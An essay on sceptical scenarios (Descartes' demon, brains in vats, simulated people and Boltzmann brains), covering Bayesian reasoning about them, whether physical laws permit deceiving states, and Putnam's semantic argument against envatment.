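# Brains in vats, simulated people and other deceived observers: how to judge whether a scenario can be ruled out

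## Deceived observers and what it means to rule them out

A deceiving scenario is one in which an observer reasons well from everything it can consciously draw on and still reaches badly wrong conclusions about its surroundings. An observer is anything that has experiences or records and draws conclusions from them. Its available information is the present experience and apparent memories it can consciously draw on now. Its hidden information is the facts about its own state or situation that it cannot consciously draw on. In a deceiving scenario, those facts would correct the observer's error if it had them. Philosophers have used such scenarios since the seventeenth century to ask what anyone knows about the outside world. More recently, physicists encountered one as an awkward consequence of some theories of the universe.

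### The standard cases

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes recalled nights when he was convinced that he was sitting by the fire in his robe while he was actually lying undressed in bed, and he could find no certain sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. Dreams gave him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five even for a sleeper. He therefore supposed that an all-powerful God might make him err even in arithmetic. Unwilling to blame a good God, he then replaced God with a malicious demon that devotes all its energy to deceiving him about the sky, the earth and his own hands.

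Dreams are arguably less vivid and coherent than waking life, and nobody explains the demon's powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* suggests that this is probably why most philosophers now prefer the brain in a vat, a brain that someone keeps alive outside a body while a computer feeds it the signals of a normal life. Gilbert Harman described the case in 1973. Hilary Putnam made it famous in 1981, though his aim was to show that the victim could not truly think it was a brain in a vat.

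A simulated person, if such a thing is possible, is a conscious being whose mind and surroundings both run on a computer. Unlike a brain in a vat, a simulated person has no biological brain. Nick Bostrom published an argument in 2003 about how many such people there might be, and much of the debate since then has been about their number.

A Boltzmann brain is an observer assembled by a random fluctuation of matter, without a deceiver, whose apparent memories record nothing. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) recounts that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed in the 1890s that the orderly world around us might be a rare fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium, and that later physicists saw a problem with this, because a lone brain is a far smaller fluctuation than a galaxy and therefore far more probable. All these cases contrast with that of an ordinary observer,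 who has a real evolutionary and personal past and whose memories mostly record what happened.

### Deception and ordinary error

People make mistakes about their surroundings all the time without being in a deceiving scenario. Descartes began with errors the senses make about very small or distant things, but he thought these gave him little reason to doubt his other beliefs. Someone who misjudges a distant figure can walk closer. A zoo visitor who suspects that the zebras are painted mules can ask a keeper or try to wipe off the paint with a wet sponge. Martin Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, calls hypotheses of this sort local. They conflict with only a few beliefs, and it is often easy to describe a procedure for checking them.

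The brain in a vat is a global hypothesis, which matters because the hypothesis also covers any check the victim could make. If the victim walks closer, the computer supplies the experience of walking closer. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, notes that the scientists at the computer could account for the apparent result of any test. Dreams fall between local and global hypotheses, since dreamers usually wake up.

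A deceived observer can still have some true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* (Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein, revised 2026) describes a demon that gives a bodiless mind the experience of having hands in front of it, while dangling real, unattached hands there. The mind's belief that there are hands in front of it is true, but only by luck, and few people would call it knowledge.

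### Two forms of the sceptical argument

Hardly anyone who writes about these cases believes they are in one. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, says that philosophers now treat scepticism as the conclusion of a paradox, in which a valid argument leads from plausible premises to an absurd result. They therefore have to find the faulty premise, and how they do so depends on which of two arguments the sceptic is using.

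The closure argument goes as follows.

1. If I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a (handless) brain in a vat.
2. I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

Premise 1 depends on the closure principle, according to which someone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it comes to know the other as well. Fred Dretske attacked the principle in 1970 with an example about zebras. A zoo visitor knows by looking that the animals are zebras, and it follows that they are not mules in disguise. Yet the stripes are no evidence against a disguise, because disguised mules would have stripes too. Comesaña and Klein point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that closure does not require the same evidence to support both beliefs. The visitor may have had good reason to dismiss the disguise before looking. I think most readers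 will find premise 1 hard to give up once they see how little it requires.

The argument therefore depends on premise 2, which is usually supported by saying that everything would seem the same to a brain in a vat. One way to develop this is to say that a brain in a vat would still believe that it was not in one, so our belief that we are not in vats does not track the truth. But knowledge does not seem to need this kind of tracking. If you leave a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun and take a half-hour phone call indoors, you know that the drink is no longer ice-cold, even though you would have believed the same had some freak event kept it cold. If knowledge did require tracking, closure would also fail, because you can track the presence of a chair in front of you without tracking the absence of vats, and the sceptic would lose premise 1.

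Smith considers a blunter reading, on which people can't know something if their experience is consistent with its being false. Premise 2 follows from this reading, but so does the conclusion, even without premise 1, because my experience is consistent with my having no hands. The reading also sets a standard that only a sceptic has any reason to accept.

The underdetermination argument leaves closure out.

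1. If I know that I have hands, I have rational support that favours this over my being a brain in a vat.
2. I have no such support.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The second step is again the doubtful one. It relies on the idea that my experience cannot favour either hypothesis because it is consistent with both. Smith's counterexample is a fair die that has landed out of sight. Everything the thrower has seen is consistent with a six and with a result from one to five, but the thrower clearly has better support for the latter. Writing the experience into the vat hypothesis, so that the hypothesis entails it, does not help the sceptic. "I have just had the experience of throwing a die, and it shows six" also entails the thrower's experience, but it is still less well supported than the hypothesis that the die shows one to five.

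This seems right to me as a reply to the argument. With the die, we know where the support comes from, because there are five faces against one. Smith holds that the non-sceptic doesn't have to supply anything similar for hands and vats, and that may be fair as a point about the burden of proof. But to judge how seriously to take the vat scenario, we need probabilities.

### Why perfect deception leaves the odds alone

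A credence is a degree of belief, which one can express as a probability. The prior of a hypothesis is the credence one gives it before some piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 : 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 3 : 4 after a positive result, or a probability of about 43%. In a group of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, which gives the same odds.

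Now let V be the hypothesis that I am the victim of a perfect deception, N the hypothesis that I am living a normal life, and E everything I experience. The rule becomes

P(V | E) / P(N | E) = [P(V) / P(N)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | N)]

Suppose I give V a prior probability of one in a million and N the rest, so that the prior odds are 1 : 999,999. A perfect deception produces the same experiences as a normal life, with the same probabilities, so P(E | V) / P(E | N) is 1 and the posterior odds are still 1 : 999,999. I can knock on the table, ask a surgeon to scan my head, or spend a year looking for flaws in my surroundings, but each result multiplies the odds by 1 again and leaves the probability of V at one in a million.

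The same calculation works against the sceptic. Learning that a victim would have exactly these experiences leaves the probability of being a victim where it started, whether that was one in a million or one half. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, Bradley (2021) sets up the debate by saying that philosophers have designed both the real-world hypothesis and its sceptical rival to entail the evidence, so any difference in their probabilities has to come from the priors.

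A vat scenario need not make the deception perfect by definition. Huemer separates a broad vat hypothesis, on which someone is stimulating my brain to have experiences of some kind, from a narrow one, which adds that those experiences are like a normal person's. The broad hypothesis predicts very little. Huemer had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours 200 times, and every picture looked like static. Nearly all the sequences of experience that someone could induce in a brain would be just as meaningless. The scientists may prefer something better than static, as a sceptic will reply, but they might equally choose constant pleasure or a comedy, and to produce normal experiences their program would have to run without a visible bug.

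Suppose, using invented figures, that the broad hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, and that one vat in a thousand would produce an orderly, humdrum human life, while normal life is certain to. Since my life has been orderly, I should put the probability that I am in a vat at about one in a billion. The sceptic can switch to the narrow hypothesis, on which an orderly life is certain. But only a thousandth of the broad hypothesis's probability belonged to vats of that kind, so the narrow one starts at one in a billion, and my having an orderly life doesn't raise it. In a reply to questions about *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer calls this "no free lunch", meaning that the extra assumption raises the likelihood but cuts the prior by the same ratio or more.

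None of this determines what the prior should be, and the one in a million was only an example. Huemer thinks the comparison overwhelmingly favours the real world. Bradley grants that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors, but finds that those priors favour the real world only slightly.

### Six ways to rule a scenario out

People mean several different things by "ruling out" a scenario, so a perfect deception may still be ruled out in some sense even if no experience can count against it.

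- The laws of a physical theory may forbid the scenario.
- It may be incoherent. If the meaning of a victim's words depends on what it has been in contact with, perhaps a lifelong brain in a vat cannot so much as think that it is one.
- It may be harmless. PhilPapers, a catalogue of philosophical research, lists as veridicalists those who hold that the vat or the simulation is compatible with the truth of our ordinary beliefs. On their view the scenario might be real, and we would not be deceived.
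- It may be possible but too rare or too costly to matter.
- Observation may reveal it. This works only against deceptions that are less than perfect, such as a computer that falls behind when its victim turns round quickly.
- One may be rationally entitled to disregard it. Crispin Wright argues that we may accept without any evidence that we are not in a sceptical scenario, because otherwise we would have no justification for believing anything. Carroll's case against Boltzmann brains is different but belongs here too: data do not refute a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, but nobody could hold such a theory true and also have good reason to believe it.

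Showing that a scenario violates physical law or is incoherent would rule it out in principle. Showing that it is rare, would take too many resources, is improbable or conflicts with what we observe rules it out only in practice, which is how we rule out most things. Showing that it is harmless, or that we are entitled to dismiss it, does neither, because the scenario could still be actual.

The practical checks and the appeal to physics both raise a worry. I believe that no laboratory can keep a brain in a vat because of what I have read and seen, but a brain in a vat could have read and seen the same things. Duncan Pritchard concludes that we may not use such background knowledge in an argument against the vat. Smith replies that this again assumes that evidence cannot favour one hypothesis over another when it is consistent with both, which the die example has already shown to be false.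 I agree with Smith on the general principle, but the worry is stronger when the scenario implies that the observations behind our physics never took place, as the Boltzmann brain scenario does.

The checks below take these ways of ruling out a scenario one at a time. They start with stating the scenario exactly and establishing what physics permits, because a vat that might produce any experience and a vat that reproduces a normal life are different hypotheses, and a reason for rejecting one may not apply to the other.

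## State the scenario exactly, then ask whether any physical theory forbids it

The phrase "brain in a vat" covers many situations. Someone may have grown the brain in the vat or taken it from a person's skull last night, and the deception may last an hour or a lifetime.

Four features distinguish most versions. The first is what produces the experience. A designer needs equipment and a motive, while chance needs neither but may need a very long time. The second is how much of the remembered past is real. This matters because a victim who grew up among trees and tables has had contact with the things its words are about. The third is whether the illusion will later fail, which determines whether anyone could ever detect it. The fourth is how many observers the scenario contains, because nobody can work out the probability of being in it without some idea of that number.

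| Scenario | What produces the experience | How much of the remembered past is real | Will the illusion fail? | How many such observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong vat | A designer with a computer | The experiences, but not the events | Only if the designer slips or stops | One for each vat someone builds |
| Recent vat | A designer with a computer | Nearly all, up to the capture | Only if the designer slips or stops | One for each vat someone builds |
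| Simulated person | A program that someone runs | Anything from none to a full simulated history | If the program shows a fault or the operators reveal it | As many as the computers can run |
| Bare Boltzmann brain | Chance | None | Almost at once, as nothing keeps the brain alive | Depends on how long the universe lasts |
| Fluctuated observer in a room | Chance | None | When the room decays or the observer looks outside | Far fewer than bare brains |
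| Dream | The sleeper's own brain | Most, though dreams can add false memories | On waking | Billions every night |

The bare brain and the observer in a room need separate rows because different evidence bears on them. Carroll imagines a scientist who denies being a Boltzmann brain because the scientist has arms, legs and surroundings far from equilibrium. A colleague replies that the scientist's body and the whole office could have fluctuated into existence together. Carroll also points out that many fluctuated observers would be fooled only for a time. They would revise their theories when, for instance, their telescopes stopped detecting the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

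### Deceiving and surprising states

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller disagree about whether the external world is fundamental. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, the view that the states of observers are fundamental and the physical world emerges from them. Their joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (2026), draws a distinction that is useful whichever of them is right.

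An observer's total state x = (c, u) consists of a part c that the observer can consciously draw on and an unconscious part u. In a deceiving state, a rational agent who had only c would draw wildly different conclusions from one who had all of x. In a surprising state, the two agents would mostly agree, but u occasionally has an important consequence that nothing in c suggests.

The example of a surprising state, an insect crawling over the edge of a table, comes from Müller (2019), *Law without law*. The insect's nervous system may contain enough information to indicate the edge even though the insect isn't aware of it. An agent who knew only c and an agent who knew x would agree about the tabletop and the light in the room but disagree about the next step. McQueen and Müller treat the difference between the two kinds of state as a matter of degree.

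Their example of a deceiving state is a brain in a vat whose simulated life will later show some observable difference, such as someone telling the victim the truth. This condition matters because without such a difference, the victim would expect life to go on as usual and its predictions about its own experience would all come true, even though its conclusions about its surroundings might be badly wrong.

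The unconscious part of an observer's state may not contain the correction either. A brain in a skull and a brain in a vat could match atom for atom, and they would then share u as well as c. Similarly, McQueen and Müller include an argument that nearly all Boltzmann brains would have conscious and unconscious states with almost no correlation to their environment. Even if such a brain knew its own state completely, it could infer almost nothing about its surroundings. Hidden information therefore covers the observer's situation as well as u.

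### An argument that the laws permit deception

McQueen and Müller say it "seems clear" that every physical theory with some notion of an observer allows deceiving states in principle. Their only argument is that brains in vats should be conceivable in essentially all physical backgrounds. But people can conceive of things the laws of physics forbid, such as spaceships that outrun light. Still, one can supply an argument for the claim.

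1. What an observer has consciously available depends on only a limited part of the world, such as the state of its brain.
2. The laws allow that part to be in the same state in different surroundings or after a different history.
3. So the laws allow the same available information to go with different facts.
4. Some of those facts are ones about which the information supports a confident belief.
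5. So the laws allow an observer to reason well and be badly wrong.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. The far side of the Moon could have one more crater without anybody being deceived, because nobody's experience supports a firm belief about the exact number. But suppose the difference is between a kitchen and a vat. Reasoning that uses only c gives the same answer wherever c occurs, so if it leads to "I am in a kitchen", that answer is wrong in the vat. The observer could avoid the error by concluding nothing, but then it would not know it was in a kitchen when it was in one.

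### Whether experience needs the right history

Premise 1 allows experience to depend on more than the brain. If experience also requires a body, a deceiver must build a false environment around a whole person, which is more work but no different in principle. The premise fails only if experience depends on everything that exists, or on something a physical duplicate would lack.

People who argue that a duplicate would lack something usually point to its history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home and appears to greet his friends. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it had never been in causal contact with the things its words seem to be about. This is a form of content externalism, and it concerns what a duplicate could think more than what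 it would feel. Fred Dretske later extended the argument to experience. On his view, a brain state is an experience only because it has an evolved function of carrying information, so the swamp copy, which has no evolutionary past, would have no experiences.

If Dretske is right, nothing that fluctuates into existence has experiences, and both kinds of Boltzmann observer can be removed from the table. Anyone having an experience could then infer that they have a history. But the victim of a recent kidnapping and the dreamer both have ordinary pasts, and a lifelong vat brain grown from human cells would inherit the evolutionary past that Dretske requires. The simulated person is harder to classify because it is unclear whether being designed, or copied from a human brain, would count as the right kind of history.

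The restriction comes from a theory of mind, not from physics. The laws of physics still allow the swamp copy to form and to say everything Davidson would have said. Dretske's view implies that two bodies could match atom for atom and behave identically while only one of them felt pain. That is hard to believe, and even those who accept it need another reason to dismiss the scenario in which a brain was only recently put in a vat.

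### The same brain with a different past

Premise 2 claims that the same brain state could arise from different histories. Carroll supports something close to this by observing that the known laws of physics are memoryless, or Markovian, meaning that a system's present state is enough to determine what it does next, or the probabilities of what it could do next. A photograph of a birthday party is normally evidence that a party took place, but one that fluctuated into existence would give no reason to think so.

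Memorylessness supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because it concerns how the present leads to the future, while premise 2 concerns how many pasts could have led to the present. If a theory is deterministic, only one past seems possible. Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, counts a theory as deterministic if any two histories it allows that agree at one time agree at all times. Under that definition, the whole present fixes the whole past.

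The premise survives because a brain is only part of the present. Consider a toy world with a memory m and an environment e, each of which is either 0 or 1. At each tick the memory flips if e is 1 and stays as it is if e is 0, and the environment never changes. Here are two histories, written as (m, e):

(0, 1) → (1, 1)

(1, 0) → (1, 0)

The memory ends up as 1 in both cases, although it started as 0 in one and 1 in the other. Someone could work out the past exactly by reading both numbers, but not by reading only the memory. A real brain is like someone who can read only the memory, because the traces that would distinguish a real childhood from an invented one may lie outside the brain.

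Under memoryless laws, a brain with a real childhood and a duplicate without one will continue to match as long as they receive the same inputs. If the laws are partly random, the two will instead have the same probabilities of each later state. This matters because even a short thought takes time, and if the laws depended on history, the two brains might diverge before either finished thinking.

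Some recent work casts doubt on whether the laws are memoryless. *Quantum Systems as Indivisible Stochastic Processes* (2025) reformulates quantum theory by treating closed quantum systems as intrinsically non-Markovian. *A Deflationary Account of Quantum Theory* (2026) sets out a version in which the laws give the probabilities of later configurations only from certain starting times, and many fuller processes that depend on history in different ways fit the same laws. If this is correct, Carroll's reason for expecting duplicates to stay alike needs restating. But the laws still don't guarantee that a brain's memories are true, because they leave so much of the history open.

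### The same brain in different surroundings

Bahiru, Belin and colleagues (2023) study a precise version of the question about surroundings in *Holography and Localization of Information in Quantum Gravity*. They ask whether one can change the state of a region of space without changing anything outside it. For a simple classical field one can, because its starting values in different places are independent. In electromagnetism, the field at the region's surface reveals the total charge inside, and gravity reveals the total mass in a similar way. But many different interiors have the same totals. For example, a quiet star and a collapsing cloud of the same mass have the same gravitational field outside them if both are spherical.

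Quantum field theory adds a complication, because neighbouring regions are normally entangled, which means that their states are correlated in a way that prevents a complete description of each on its own. Physicists nonetheless expect that one can set the states of two regions independently if a buffer separates them. The buffer costs energy. Bahiru and colleagues give a rough estimate which, for three dimensions of space, makes the energy proportional to the surface area A and inversely proportional to the cube of the buffer's thickness ε:

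E ∝ A / ε³

Halving the buffer's thickness multiplies the energy needed by eight, but a buffer as thick as a skull would need only a tiny amount. These theories therefore allow a brain to stay in the same state while a laboratory replaces the street outside, as long as the brain receives the same signals.

### Theories that would force a correlation

A theory could block the argument if its laws ensured that whenever a brain is in a state that supports a belief about its surroundings, the belief is at least roughly true. Laws that only correlated the brain with something, not necessarily its surroundings, would not be enough.

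Quantum gravity may contain correlations that ordinary field theory lacks. *Holography of Information in AdS/CFT* (2022) describes a principle that all the information in space at one time is also available near the boundary of space. The state near the boundary would then fix the state everywhere else, and distant laboratories might not be independent of each other. But the principle is about the boundary of space, so it doesn't imply that the state of a brain fixes its surroundings.

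Even an observer at the boundary could make only limited use of the principle. *The Fate of Information Localizability and Holography in Quantum Gravity* (Geng, Jafferis and colleagues, 2025) studies anti-de Sitter space, a model spacetime that physicists use because it has a convenient boundary. Measurements near the boundary can detect a particle in an otherwise empty interior before any signal from it could arrive, but the method can fail if the interior contains enough matter, because the matter provides landmarks that locate the particle without reference to the boundary. Bahiru and colleagues add that any state containing observers who can do experiments is likely to contain such landmarks. They don't expect the interior to be exactly independent of the boundary in a full theory of quantum gravity, but they find evidence that it is at every order of the standard approximation.

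Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, review arguments that quantum gravity allows only a single quantum state for a universe that is finite and has no boundary. Taken literally, this means a brain in such a universe could not have had different surroundings. They propose including the observer in the calculation. An observer with S degrees of freedom can then describe its experience with a theory that has roughly e^S independent states, and for a human the error in that description is of the order of e^(−10²⁴). *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) gives an explicit model with an observer and more than one available state. If either approach is right, including an observer restores the variety that premise 2 needs.

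Another proposal would make it a law that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, meaning a highly ordered one. Chen (2020) defends this as a candidate for a fundamental law in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*. The proposal bears on memory because, as Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker says in a passage quoted in *The Thermodynamic Arrow*, an improbable state can count as a record of the past only if a still less probable state came before it. Such a law would exclude Boltzmann's own proposal, which has no orderly beginning. It wouldn't prevent brains from fluctuating into existence long after an orderly beginning, which is the case that worries cosmologists now.

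Strong determinism is an exception, so the claim about every physical theory is too strong. Chen uses the term for a theory whose laws permit exactly one history of the universe. Such laws allow the same brain state to occur in different surroundings only if both cases occur in that one history. Suppose the history contains people but no vats, deceptive simulations, convincing dreams or fluctuated brains. The theory would then have a notion of an observer and still exclude deception.

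This does little to protect actual observers. Chen's realistic example, the Everettian Wentaculus, combines many-worlds quantum mechanics with a law that picks out a unique initial state. The single history it allows is that of a multiverse, so the same state of mind might occur in more than one branch. Chen notes that observers could still be uncertain where they are in the multiverse. People also dream, so no theory that is true of our world can forbid convincing false experience altogether, although dreamers seldom reason well enough to count as clear cases.

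### How an observer could arrive at the wrong physics

A deception could also extend to the observations behind the laws that this argument relies on. Tests of Bell's inequality with entangled photons show how. The inequality limits the correlations between the results if each photon carries fixed instructions and nothing passes between the detectors faster than light. In its most familiar version, a certain combination of correlations can be at most 2, while quantum mechanics predicts values up to about 2.83. Real experiments exceed the limit, so physicists have rejected theories that make both assumptions, known as local hidden-variable theories.

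Inamori (2018), in *The general invariance of physical laws*, supposes that an adversary has rigged the equipment to output a predetermined series of results that obey the inequality, whatever the photons do. The experimenter, who sees only the readout, reasons correctly from it and concludes that quantum mechanics is flawed and that hidden variables remain possible.

Conversely, the true laws might involve local hidden variables while an adversary doctors every experiment to show a violation of a Bell inequality. Faking a single experiment would take only ordinary technology, because a computer that receives both detector settings before it prints either result can print whatever correlations its programmer wants. Inamori leaves open whether an adversary could doctor all the relevant experiments in the world. Looking up old results would not expose the fraud, since reading a notebook is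 another observation that the adversary could corrupt.

The adversary still has to obey the true laws of physics. Inamori proposes to call a feature of those laws fundamental only if it would appear the same through every mechanism they allow, though he doesn't know which features would pass. In his extreme case, the experimenter's only contact with the world is a typed conversation. He doubts that such an experimenter could ever have learned what the words meant, which is a reason to doubt that the other party could invent any physics it liked.

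The possibility of tampering weakens a finding that the known laws of physics forbid deception more than it weakens a finding that they permit it. Deceived physicists might also conclude that the laws forbid deception. A finding that the laws permit it is more robust because deception is possible if those laws are correct, and is already happening if they seem correct only because someone has tampered with the evidence. Only an honest mistake about the laws would leave the question open.

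### Permitted does not mean common

The laws of mechanics allow all the air in a room to gather in its left half. For just 100 molecules, each equally likely to be on either side, the probability of finding them all on the left is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, and a room contains vastly more. People can therefore agree that a deception is possible but disagree about whether to worry. For example, *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) accepts that Boltzmann brains are possible in principle but argues that the usual case for thinking we are such brains contradicts itself.

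McQueen and Müller offer an answer to the Boltzmann brain problem that does not assume in advance that deceiving states are impossible or unlikely. They set aside the separate question of how often such states occur in practice, though they mention that we might expect them to be rare because evolution may have largely optimised us to avoid deep deception.

That reason is strongest for surprising states, since an animal that keeps walking off edges will leave fewer descendants. It is much weaker for vats. As far as anyone knows, none of our ancestors was ever in a vat, so natural selection had no opportunity to favour those who could tell if they were. The reason doesn't apply to a Boltzmann brain, because it has no ancestors.

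## Ask whether the victim could think that it is a brain in a vat

As far as anyone can tell, physics permits a brain to spend its whole life in a vat, but such a brain might be unable to think that it is in one. Hilary Putnam argued in *Brains in a vat* (1981) that it could not think this, because it would never have encountered brains or vats. If the argument works, anyone who can wonder whether they have always been a brain in a vat can conclude that they have not.

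### The ant and the causal condition

Putnam starts with an ant crawling over sand, leaving a trail that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* makes the same point about sounds. Someone who happens to make the sound "Genghis Khan" while sneezing has not referred to the Mongol conqueror if they have never heard of him.

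Putnam thought the same of mental images. Anthony Brueckner retells his example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* (2004). A Martian on a planet without trees sees a blob of paint that happens to be tree-shaped, and forms a mental image exactly like your image of a tree. Putnam's intuition is that the Martian's image does not represent a tree, because nothing connects it with any tree.

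He proposed that nobody can refer to certain kinds of things, such as trees, without some causal contact with them or with things in terms of which they could be described. The contact may run through other people, which is how someone who has never left Norway can talk about kangaroos. He offered this causal condition as necessary for reference, not as sufficient.

Putnam had already imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different molecular structure, XYZ. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth know no chemistry, and both call the local liquid "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, and that this was already so in 1750, before anyone on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts, and the resulting view is called content externalism. We take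 an arborist who says that there are elms in Bloomington to believe that there are elms in Bloomington, so if two speakers' words differ in meaning, their beliefs differ too.

One reason to accept it is that the alternative makes disagreement hard to understand. Suppose you think all cats have fur, I know that some don't, and a hairless cat runs past. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer explains in the New Statesman (2025) that if each person's own use of a word determined its meaning, we would mean different things by "cat" and both be right about the animal. But one of us has surely made a mistake about cats.

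### A universe of brains in vats

Putnam's version of the vat story leaves out the usual scientist. In his universe, every sentient being is and always has been a brain in a vat, and the automatic machinery that tends them came into existence by chance. The *Internet Encyclopedia* entry explains that if there were a scientist who had seen trees, a victim might pick up the word "tree" from him, and the word could then refer to trees.

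A brain in Putnam's universe has experiences just like our experiences of trees, and something in it works as the word "tree". Putnam suggested three things the word might refer to, and the brain's sentences have different truth conditions under each.

| What "tree" refers to | "There is a tree" is true when | "I am a brain in a vat" is true when |
|---|---|---|
| Trees in the image, meaning in the brain's own run of experience | The brain has the experience of a tree | The brain has the experience of being a brain in a vat |
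| The electrical impulses that cause tree experiences | Those impulses are arriving | The brain is in a certain electrical state |
| The program features that produce those impulses | Those features are at work | The brain is one program feature inside another |

On all three options the brain is mostly right about trees, a conclusion that David Chalmers defends on other grounds. On the first option, "I am a brain in a vat" is false because the brain has the experience of a life with arms and legs. On the third, it is false because the brain is made of cells and is not part of a program. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia*, it's less clear that the sentence is false on the second option, where words refer to electrical impulses, since the brain might happen to be in the state that would make the sentence true. A defender of Putnam can answer that this state should be the one that produces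 the experience of being in a vat, which the brain never has.

Brueckner prefers to say that the brain's word "tree" refers to features of the computer program, because those features cause the brain's uses of the word much as trees cause ours. He extends the idea to Descartes's demon. If the demon is in a particular state whenever it produces a tree experience, the victim's word "tree" refers to that state.

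Putnam concluded that if we are brains in a vat, the sentence "We are brains in a vat" is false. He compared the sentence to "All general statements are false", which might seem true until one notices that it is itself a general statement.

### From a false sentence to a fact about the world

Showing that a sentence is false does not yet show where I am, because the sentence's meaning depends on where I am. Brueckner's 1986 disjunctive argument makes the missing step explicit. Here, "envatted" means being a brain in Putnam's universe, and vat-English is the language of such a brain. A brain* is the program feature that causes experiences of brains, and a vat* is the program feature that causes experiences of vats.

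1. Either I am envatted and speak vat-English, or I am not envatted and speak English.
2. If I am envatted, my sentence "I am envatted" is true only if I am a brain* in a vat*.
3. If I am envatted, I am not a brain* in a vat*.
4. If I am not envatted, my sentence "I am envatted" is true only if I am envatted.
5. So my sentence "I am envatted" is false in either case, and "I am not envatted" is true.
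6. My sentence "I am not envatted" is true if and only if I am not envatted.
7. So I am not envatted.

The argument depends mainly on premise 6. This premise is an instance of disquotation, which means stating when a sentence is true by repeating it without the quotation marks. Brueckner objected that premise 6 gives the right truth condition only if I speak English, so I would have to know that I am not a brain in a vat before I could rely on it.

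A simpler argument avoids having to say what an envatted brain's words refer to.

1. When an envatted brain uses the word "tree", it is not referring to trees.
2. When I use the word, I am.
3. So I am not envatted.

Premise 1 comes from the causal condition. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is too strong, because my word "tree" can refer to trees only if there are trees, and a sceptic will not grant that there are. Brueckner therefore weakened it to "If my word 'tree' refers to anything, it refers to trees." This is true even in a world without trees, but the conclusion no longer follows unless we strengthen premise 1 to "An envatted brain's word 'tree' refers to something other than trees." Much of the argument then depends on what we can say about the victim's words rather than on what I know about my own.

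### Which language am I speaking?

The objection to disquotation is part of a wider worry about externalism, the view that the environment partly determines what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) points out that if externalism is true, Descartes may have been unable to know that he was thinking of elms and not beeches while he suspended judgement about his surroundings. Similarly, it seems I can't know what I mean by "tree" until I know whether I am in a vat.

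The usual reply is that removing the quotation marks is safe in any language. A speaker of English and a speaker of vat-English can both truly say "If my word 'tree' refers, it refers to trees", because whatever determines the word's reference inside the quotation marks also determines it outside them. In *Semantic self-knowledge and the vat argument*, Joshua Thorpe (2018) distinguishes this disquotational knowledge from comparative knowledge, which is knowing whether two thoughts have the same content. Suppose someone on Earth who doesn't know what water is made of hears about XYZ and agrees to call it "twater". They know what they are thinking when they think that water is wet or that twater is wet, but they need chemistry to find out whether these are the same thought.

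Falvey and Owens argued in 1994 that the vat argument needs comparative knowledge. To know its premise, that an envatted brain could not think what I think with the words "I am envatted", I would have to know that my thought differs from the one the brain has when it uses the same words. Thorpe replies that the premise is true whichever thought I am having. If my words are about real brains in vats, it is true for Putnam's reasons. If they are about illusory ones, the premise means that an illusory brain in a vat could not think that it was one, which is also true because an illusory brain, like a person who appears in a dream, does not think at all.

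An envatted brain could also go through the whole argument and reach the words "I am not envatted". But its words would not express Putnam's argument, so this does not mean that I have proved no more than it has. Brueckner compares the brain to someone on Alpha Centauri who uses exactly these sentences to prove that muons move rapidly. That use makes no difference to what the sentences prove here.

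These replies address the charge of circularity, but not a difficulty that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises about the argument's other premise. Someone who has set aside every belief about their surroundings, and who trusts disquotation, will accept "If I am envatted, my word 'brain' refers to brains." To use the argument, they must also accept that if they are envatted, the word does not refer to brains. The two statements are consistent, and together they imply that the person is not envatted. But anyone who takes the possibility seriously will ask which statement to keep if they turn out to be envatted, and disquotation looks like the safer choice.

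The entry's solution is to stop setting those beliefs aside. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood. Without the later discovery that it is the centre of the nervous system, nobody would have any reason to think that a brain in a vat could have experiences. The sceptic's scenario relies on ordinary science, so the reply may rely on it too. This makes both premises reasonable, but the argument now shows only that people who start from their ordinary beliefs need not give them up because of the vat scenario, and it doesn't help anyone who has already given them up.

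### What we know about trees only from experience

Rinner (2016), in *Brains in Vats and Semantic Externalism*, accepts that disquotation is not circular but argues that none of the three main versions of the argument shows the vat hypothesis to be inconsistent with externalism. The repaired simple argument needs the victim's word "tree" to refer to something other than trees. If the word refers to program features, the argument must assume that trees are not program features. We know that only from experience, so an argument meant to answer doubts about all experience can't use it. Putnam himself had allowed a similar possibility when he said that cats might turn out to be robots. His original argument has the same problem, because it assumes that a brain in a vat is not a program feature.

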